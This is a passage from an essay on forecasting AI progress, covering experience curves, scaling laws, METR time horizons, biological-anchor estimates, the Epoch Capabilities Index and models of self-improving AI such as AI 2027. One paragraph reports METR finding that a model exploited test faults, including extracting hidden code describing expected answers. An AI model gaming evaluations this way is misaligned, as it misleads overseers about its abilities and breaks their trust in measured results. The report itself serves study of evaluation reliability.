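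Wright's law did slightly better, but production usually grew exponentially too, so the two rules gave nearly the same forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two rules usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so forecasters could not protect themselves against error by using both.

Even a well-established trend left a wide range of possible outcomes. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

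Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow. They treated the logarithm of a product's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Each year the log cost changes by an average amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock *n*ₜ, which has standard deviation *K*. Nothing pulls the cost back to its old path after a shock, so the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the drift from *m* years of data and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is about

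*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ term comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The τ²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated drift, which recurs in every year of the forecast. This second term is larger when τ is greater than *m*, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the data go back, the main source of error is the estimated growth rate.

For solar panels, *K* is about 0.15. With 20 years of data, one standard error is a factor of about 1.45 for a forecast five years ahead and 3.7 for one thirty years ahead. The observed squared errors were about twice what the formula gives, because unusually fast years tended to cluster together, as did slow ones. Doubling the squared error would raise the two factors to about 1.7 and 6.3.

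AI forecasters usually want a date, and they can estimate its error in years by dividing the error in the log cost by the drift. Solar panels got about 10% cheaper each year, so by the simple formula one standard error is nearly four years for a five-year forecast and 13 years for a thirty-year forecast. Transistor costs had larger shocks (*K* = 0.24) but fell about five times as fast, so the errors are only 1.2 and 4.2 years. A fast trend can therefore give a more precise date than a slow one even if it is more erratic. This should help AI forecasters, since most measures of AI rise quickly.

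The data are an easier case than AI in other ways. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster does not know in advance which technologies will improve. They also tracked the cost of roughly the same product from year to year. Some of these products, such as televisions, improved a great deal, but AI changes much more because new models do things that older ones could not do at any price.

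### From cheaper chips to useful work

A forecaster who uses chip prices to predict general AI has to assume that cheaper chips lead to larger training runs, that larger runs produce models that predict text better, that those models score higher on tests, and that models with higher scores do more useful work. Each of these assumptions can fail, and the later ones rely on less regular relationships.

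Training runs have grown much faster than chips have improved. Suppose the compute in the largest run grows fivefold a year, roughly the pace of recent years, while the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years. Better chips then multiply compute by about 1.4 a year, and companies have to spend more or train for longer to supply the remaining factor of 3.5. If they did this through spending alone, a company with a billion-dollar training run would need one costing about $550 billion five years later. Forecasting training compute therefore depends mostly on forecasting budgets, and the long record of Moore's law provides little evidence about those.

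The link from compute to text prediction is remarkably steady. Developers measure prediction with a quantity called *loss*, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that actually comes next. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted this *scaling law* to several hundred models:

*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of word fragments in its training text. The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Ten times the compute cuts the rest of the loss by about 30% if the developer divides the extra compute well between a larger model and more text. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

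That is an excellent narrow forecast, but scaling laws have limits too. An earlier law from OpenAI led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on. DeepMind showed this by training a model a quarter the size of its previous one on far more text and getting better results. Extrapolating a scaling law also requires assuming that developers can keep finding suitable text.

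Loss can fall smoothly while a test score jumps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the answer. The model solves the problem with probability *p*¹⁰, which is 0.1% when *p* is 50%, 11% when *p* is 80% and 60% when *p* is 95%. Someone who sees only the final answers will think the ability appeared suddenly. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in AI abilities came from this kind of all-or-nothing marking. A forecaster who can measure the individual steps may be able to predict the jump. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems by extrapolating from smaller models, but it also reported a test on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

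A test score also cannot rise above 100%. Forecasters can allow for this by working with log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper limit. On this scale, the improvement that raises a score from 10% to 20% would raise a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% to only 95%. Large improvements in a model therefore add few points near the top. Researchers then switch to a harder test, and forecasters have only a short record of scores on it to extrapolate from.

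No trend exists for a task that AI cannot yet do at all. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI systems could do. The table doesn't include programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images. Erdil also recalls that in 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come toward human-level ability in twenty years, and extrapolated that getting there would take a century or more. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often better for tasks that AI can already do a little, and reasoning from the difficulty of the task is better for those it can't do. If he is right, trends are more useful for forecasting narrow milestones than for forecasting the abilities that would make AI general.

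### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons avoid much of this chain by measuring whole tasks. METR collected 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and hired skilled people to do many of them as quickly as they could. A program decides whether each AI attempt has succeeded. For each AI system, METR then fits a curve:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. A more capable system has a higher α, and β sets how sharply *p* falls each time *t* doubles. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

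A system with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the time a system spends on them, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

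Anthropic's Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that the main weakness of current AI is unreliability. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If so, requiring 80% success mostly makes the forecast date later. Going from 3.1 to 16 hours takes about 2.4 doublings, or less than ten months if horizons double every four months.

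A 99% standard would be much harder to meet. If the curve through Mythos's two horizons still held at 99%, its horizon there would be only about four minutes. Nobody has measured this, because METR would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. Marcus's objection therefore matters a good deal for work where mistakes are serious and hard to notice.

The estimated growth rate depends on the period used. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the 50% horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After revising its tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 48-fold if it doubled every 196 days and about 5,000-fold if it doubled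 every 89 days. The whole series provides more data, but the recent part may be a better guide if AI training methods have changed.

Part of the acceleration came from the revision itself. With the new tasks, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR believes the new tasks are better overall but probably have a slightly different range of difficulty.

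The measurements have become much less certain as AI has improved. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Those limits are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

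Cheating caused an even larger uncertainty in June 2026. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. A forecast of the horizon at the end of 2026 could have been right or wrong depending only on how the cheating was counted.

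Each doubling of task length may also not be an equal step in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that thirty-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's. They do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding suggests that the observed relationship between human time and difficulty may not hold for tasks much longer than those METR has tested.

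### Extending the horizon to a working year

A forecaster might extend the trend until AI can complete a task that takes a person a full working year, about 2,000 hours. From Mythos's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, this requires log₂(2,000/3.1) = 9.3 doublings. Counting from May 2026, when METR published that result, the date depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Wait | Date reached |
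|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.3 years | August 2028 |
| 4 months | 3.1 years | June 2029 |
| 7 months | 5.4 years | October 2031 |

These dates are closer together than those for HLMI or the singularity. An error in the threshold also has a fairly small effect. Requiring a task three working years long would add 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend to tasks that take a working year in the same way, and repeats the calculation with 10,000 random selections of models to get ranges for the date. These ranges show how much the date depends on which models are in the sample. They don't account for uncertainty about METR's tasks or the possibility that the trend will change.

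*METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect slower growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. Developers could increase this training very quickly while it used a small share of their compute, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as their total compute. The argument is plausible, though developers might find better ways to use the same compute.

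We could forecast the horizon perfectly and still not know what AI could do in a company. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses the trend to forecast an "automated coder", which it defines by whether an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Daniel Kokotajlo had thought this required an 80% horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced the requirement to one year. This may have been sensible, but he relied on a general impression of the model, since METR has no way to measure which horizon is enough.

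METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Its tasks are for someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor, whereas an experienced employee relies on knowledge of the code and of earlier conversations. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic checks for success, but many jobs involve working with other people towards changing goals. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole.

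METR tested AI systems on a project outside its own task set, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed, and cost about $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. People were still cheaper for larger improvements. This is one unusual, heavily optimised project, but it shows that a long time horizon need not give AI an advantage in open-ended research.

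In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five other tests, including a version of the speedrun. In November it returned to time horizons, using longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but AI did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

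The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. He bases this on data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. The length of research task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations implied. These data are better evidence of what AI can do at work than a test score is, but they cover only four months. Employees may also give AI harder and vaguer tasks as it improves, which would hold down the measured task length even if AI were improving quickly. Nobody can separate slow improvement from harder tasks without giving old and new models the same real work.

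### Comparing computers with brains

Before anyone could measure AI on long tasks, forecasters compared computers with the human brain. Erdil reports that Ray Kurzweil estimated in 1999 that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, and combined this with Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the computing needed to match the retina. By this estimate, Deep Blue had about 3% of the power of a human brain when it beat Kasparov. Moravec thought this supported his estimate, because Kasparov's brain could plausibly be 3% efficient at chess.

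The chess result was a much weaker test of Moravec's estimate than he suggested. If Deep Blue had needed 0.3% or 30% of a brain's power, he could have kept his estimate by changing his assumption about how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. Chess forecasters could see the effect of faster hardware in a program's rating, but hardware can reach the brain's estimated speed with no visible effect on progress toward human-level AI. A Japanese supercomputer passed 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2011 without producing human-level AI. This did not refute Kurzweil, who could say that such machines were still too expensive and that the software had yet to catch up.

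The most elaborate forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra used several biological quantities to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of the time. Her estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation a human brain does while growing up, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution. She gave each estimate a probability, and assigned most of the probability to estimates in between, which combined the brain's size with assumptions about how much experience a machine of that size would need. She then projected improvements in algorithms, chip prices and spending to work out when a developer could afford the training run. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

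The faster compute grows, the less an error in the estimated requirement changes the forecast date. If compute grows fivefold a year, each extra factor of ten takes 1/log₁₀ 5 = 1.4 years, so a forecaster who misjudges the brain's computation by a factor of 100 would be wrong about the date by less than three years. The gap from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP is 17 factors of ten, or about 24 years at that rate. But spending cannot grow fast enough to sustain that rate for so long. Once spending levels off, if computing per dollar doubles every two years, compute grows tenfold only every 6.6 years. Uncertainty about the higher estimates could then shift the date by many decades.

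Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the whole method was unsound. He thought brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to what the other needs, and that a new algorithm could change the requirement by a huge factor. He also pointed out that Moravec had used similar reasoning in 1988 to expect human-level AI by about 2010. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was most useful for setting rough limits. Researchers who search deliberately should need less computation than evolution used to produce human intelligence by blind search, so the evolutionary figure is a plausible upper limit.

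This defence is reasonable, but it gives up most of the precision of a date. Even the upper limit may be too low, because evolution's training environment was a whole planet, which would take more computation to simulate than the nervous systems themselves. As a prediction of how much compute would be enough, the lower figure has already failed. Erdil says the largest training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP around 2023 and concludes that current algorithms are still worse than the brain's in many respects.

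Erdil turned this uncertainty into a probability. He assumed that discovering good enough algorithms would take more total compute than researchers have used so far (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP, by his estimate) but no more than 10⁴⁵ FLOP. He gave every factor of ten in that range the same chance. If total compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, researchers will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten, which gives them a 16–20% chance of finding the algorithms by then. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, then argued that the true figure was higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more compute. The equal chances reflect ignorance about how much compute is needed, and no observation of past AI progress supports them.

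Cotra's forecasts show how much sooner narrow predictions can be checked. She realised within weeks that her January 2026 predictions about software engineering were too low, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. But six years after her report on biological anchors, nobody can say which of its higher estimates was closest.

### Whether averages are easier to forecast

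An average of many AI tests might be easier to forecast than any single breakthrough, because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. If each of *n* test results varies with standard deviation σ, and each pair has correlation ρ, their average has standard deviation

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

AI test scores tend to rise together, as they did in the 2022 tournament, so averaging them reduces variation less than averaging independent scores would. With 40 independent tests, the standard deviation of the average is 16% of a single test's. If each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, it is 72%, and adding more tests could never bring it below 71%.

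The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best example of such an average. It gives each model an ability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and chooses these numbers so that the expected scores fit the published ones:

expected score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch AI can replace a saturated test in its index without starting a new series, because models tested on both an easy test and a hard one link the two. The index can also be steadier than a single measure. Marcus notes that while Mythos's time horizon caused alarm, the model was not far from the existing trend on the index.

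The trend was not steady, however. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Extending the old trend from April 2024 would have produced a forecast of about 150 for September 2026. GPT-5 reached that level in August 2025, and by September 2026 the best score was 167, which the old trend would not have reached until late 2028.

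The change came around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering, so one new method affected the whole average, much as neural networks changed the trend in Go. Still, a two-year error is small compared with the 25-year error on the Putnam competition. The counterargument is therefore partly right, because a broad quantity can be easier to forecast than a narrow event if people measure it regularly.

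But a forecast of the index can't tell us when general AI will arrive, because nobody knows what score general AI would have. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI could double every score without changing what the index measures. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off of combining many tests, whereas METR's results are at least in hours of human work. The index also depends on tests that people can mark, so it may miss the kinds of judgement on which AI did poorly in METR's November study. Extrapolating the index ten years ahead would also require assuming that AI research continues at about the same pace, even if AI systems come to do much of it.

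## Models of self-improving AI and rapid social change

If AI systems take over AI research, better AI will produce further improvements faster. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this feedback, which makes its date hard to forecast, as a single equation shows.

### Growth that speeds itself up

Let *A* stand for the capability of AI, measured so that *A* = 1 today, and suppose that

d*A*/d*t* = *rA*^(1+β)

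The left side is how fast capability rises. The constant *r* sets the initial pace, and β sets how much each gain speeds up later gains. If β is zero, *A* grows by the same percentage every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If β is negative, growth gradually loses pace. If β is above zero, the percentage itself keeps rising, and the solution is

*A* = (1 − β*rt*)^(−1/β)

This becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(β*r*). If *r* is 0.5 per year, that takes 4 years when β is 0.5 and 20 years when β is 0.1. Exponential growth never becomes infinite. When β is 0.5, the first doubling takes 14 months and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years.

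| Years from now | *A* if β = 0 | *A* if β = 0.1 | *A* if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.48 | 5.08 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 5.75 | 6.85 | 64 |

After a year, the highest figure is only 8% above the lowest. A forecaster would not know *r* either, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. An exponential curve with *r* = 0.575 matches the β = 0.5 curve at the beginning and end of the first year and stays within about 2% of it in between, a gap far too small for any measure of AI capability to detect.

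AI capability cannot become infinite, because computers need chips, energy and cooling. The equation must therefore stop applying some time before the date it gives for infinity, and early data provide almost no information about when. A finite target is easier to date. Raising β from 0, which gives exponential growth, to 0.1 shortens the time needed to reach 1,000 times present capability from 13.8 years to 10. The same change makes the equation predict infinite capability in 20 years, whereas exponential growth never reaches it.

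People have made forecasts of this kind before. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how in 1904 the historian Henry Adams started from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling and extended his "Law of Acceleration" to human thought. He expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation like the one above to two thousand years of population estimates, and their curve reached an infinite population on 13 November 2026. The curve fitted past data well, but population growth began to slow around 1970 as people had smaller families.

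### *AI 2027* and its first model

The best-known recent forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In this scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming early in 2027 and has superintelligent AI by about the end of the year. Kokotajlo had some standing as a forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls his earlier essay a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years, though the blog's author also helped write *AI 2027*.

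Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was 2028. Newspapers later reported that he had pushed back his forecast, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says their reports contained substantial errors.

The group supported the scenario with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's programming much faster and more cheaply than its staff. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the model's code and concluded that the model was bad. He particularly criticized a curve that the forecasters considered about 40% likely. On this curve, METR's time horizon first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

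All the doublings then take a total of 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. This date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so even a system that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon at the same time. In the feedback equation, this curve has a β of about 0.15.

titotal found little evidence for the 10%. To show how much the choice of curve mattered, he fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the data about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He also ran the model's formula for research speed backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up research on algorithms by only 3–30%.

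*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* disputed most of the criticisms. The forecasters accepted that some of their numbers were guesses, but argued that a forecast without a model is also guesswork and is harder to check. They thought AI would eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would require the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point. They also challenged critics to produce a better model.

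The response reports that correcting the problems titotal and another critic had found moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using forecaster Eli Lifland's settings. A superhuman coder in 2027 is still possible, but the original model was not precise enough to distinguish 2027 from 2030.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a replacement, the *AI Futures Model*, which has three stages. The first ends with the automated coder, an AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. In the second, AI improves at "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research. The final milestone is an AI that, at virtually every cognitive task, exceeds the best people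 by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

The model predicts when an automated coder will arrive using *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in software. A forecaster estimates how METR's time horizon grows with effective compute and what horizon an automated coder would need. The model then calculates when a company will have enough effective compute. It accounts for slower growth as companies run short of chips, energy and investment, and for faster growth as AI does more of the research. The model repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain numbers to produce a range of dates.

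With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrives about five years later in the new model than in the *AI 2027* model. About two of those years come from AI speeding up research less before coding is fully automated. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software permanently improved twice as fast, with no allowance for improvements becoming harder to find.

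The same change weakened the predicted intelligence explosion. In the old model, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 70% as long as the one before, so β was about 0.5. In the new model, if only research taste improves, a typical doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so β is about −0.26. The doublings still became shorter in 38% of simulations. Growing compute can sustain progress even when β is negative, and the simulated time from full research automation to superintelligence ranged from months to many years. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on this period than on the date of automation. He expected little evidence about the period in the following year, and thought disagreements about how to model it mattered more than better measurements.

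The forecasters revised their median dates for the automated coder twice in 2026:

| Forecaster | Start of 2026 | April | August | 80% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | | | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

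Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the April revisions to METR's new tasks, results from new AI systems, shorter estimates of the doubling time, and Kokotajlo lowering the required horizon from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that last change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

The group looked for other methods because it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from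 August 2026, so an automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The present uplift is very uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. In the same calculation, an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. This range is narrower than many forecasts of general AI, but it allows for error in only one of the calculation's three numbers.

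The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. However, a boom in demand or a price war could change revenue without any change in what AI can do.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo considers some reason for confidence. It is a weak reason, because the same people chose the numbers for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been unconsciously biased. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he chose his uplift settings.

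### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many predictions that people can check before any intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares them with what happened and estimates that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
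| Leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score is 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure is an average over categories. The graders preferred it to the average over individual predictions, which was 75%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. Progress on time horizons was 104% of the expected pace when they compared it with a typical run of their model, but 66% when they compared it with a graph they had published that contained an error. They also had to revise one of their starting points. In a reply to a reader, the group explained that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025 because METR's first study of the question had not yet come out.

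By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It thought the scenario's account of early 2026, which focused on coding automation, had been accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, because it had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects, which apparently had not happened. The largest error it found was in the forecast of public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the forecasters had chosen to measure it.

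At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. This assumes events will keep following the scenario's sequence, only more slowly. The graded predictions concern revenue, compute, test scores and the first useful coding agents. They don't test the claim that superintelligence follows within a year of automated coding, because someone who rejects that claim could have made the same predictions for 2025.

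More data may not settle the timing soon. The graders doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether an explosion would begin in 2027. Asked by a reader whether another year of data would narrow the forecast, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the range could also widen. The forecast spreads over more years if the automated coder starts to look further away.

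### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Most of the evidence for the feedback loop comes from programming. In METR's first randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A later METR study found that AI made developers 4% to 20% faster. METR thought this estimate was probably too low, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part.

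Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Lifland and colleagues cite surveys in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If the figures are accurate, the excess over 1 grew twelvefold. Part of the rise may come from comparing different groups and different averages, since the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Lifland and colleagues argue that employees probably overestimate the benefit, but that a constant bias would not affect the growth rate much. That is true of a constant bias, but employees may have become more enthusiastic as the tools became more famous.

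The head of Anthropic's coding tool said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Observer, 2026). This share of the output doesn't show how much longer the work would have taken without AI, because engineers may use the time they save on typing to check the code.

Faster programming speeds up only part of AI research. Suppose programming takes half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other half. Making programming four times faster would make the whole project only 1.6 times faster, and even instant programming would only double its speed. Researchers could reduce the compute their experiments need, but they couldn't eliminate it.

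Ramez Naam cites data from inside OpenAI in which AI's research tasks lengthened more slowly than extrapolations implied. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop, but the data cover only four months, too short a period to rule one out.

AI is probably speeding up AI research to some extent, but β is positive only if that speedup outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. AI companies have also been spending much more on compute, which could make capabilities rise faster even if AI contributed nothing to the research. To separate the two causes, someone would have to measure progress while holding compute and staff fixed, and no company has a commercial reason to do that.

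### Diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the feedback would be strong enough. He argues that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim that its defenders have not supported with enough evidence. Good ideas tend to become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that chips and energy supplies have physical limits.

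He also points out that exponential growth in computing has often produced only steady gains in performance. In chess, for example, each doubling of a computer's speed added a roughly constant number of rating points, and fewer at greater search depths.

Thorstad mainly argues against the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. Chalmers argued in 2010 that if people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine could build one more intelligent than itself by a similar proportion, and so on. Thorstad replies that the proportion may shrink. For example, if the first machine improves on its makers by 10% and each later improvement is half the size of the one before, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

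A simple model shows what both sides need to establish. Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far produces λ doublings of AI capability, and that AI does research at a rate proportional to its capability. This gives the feedback equation with

β = 1 − 1/λ

If λ is 2, β is 0.5 and growth explodes. Growth is exponential if λ is 1 and slower than exponential if λ is less than 1. Ideas become harder to find in all three cases. Even when λ is 2, each doubling of capability takes 1.4 times as much new research as the one before. Thorstad's evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore does not show that an explosion is impossible.

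The chip figures may even support his opponents. Transistor density doubled about twenty times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Density therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, so λ for transistors would be about 5. λ for intelligence is lower if Thorstad is right that large increases in computing bring much smaller increases in intelligence. It is also lower if AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, because adding more researchers would then achieve little.

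His objections are good reasons not to assume an explosion, but they don't rule one out. An explosion depends on whether λ is above or below 1 for AI research done by AI, which nobody can measure yet. Estimates from human research may not apply, and λ could change, for example from 2 for the first few doublings to 0.5 after that.

Fisher and Severini think that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mostly about history and philosophy, not technology. People disagree about whether machines can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict, and what shape long-term technological progress takes. Kurzweil, for example, accepts that every technology eventually levels off, but expects a new one to replace it, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. A sceptic could look at the same history and expect AI to level off without a replacement. Fisher and Severini are probably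 right that people rely on such beliefs while the evidence is thin, although a good measurement of λ would settle at least part of the argument.

### From capability to social change

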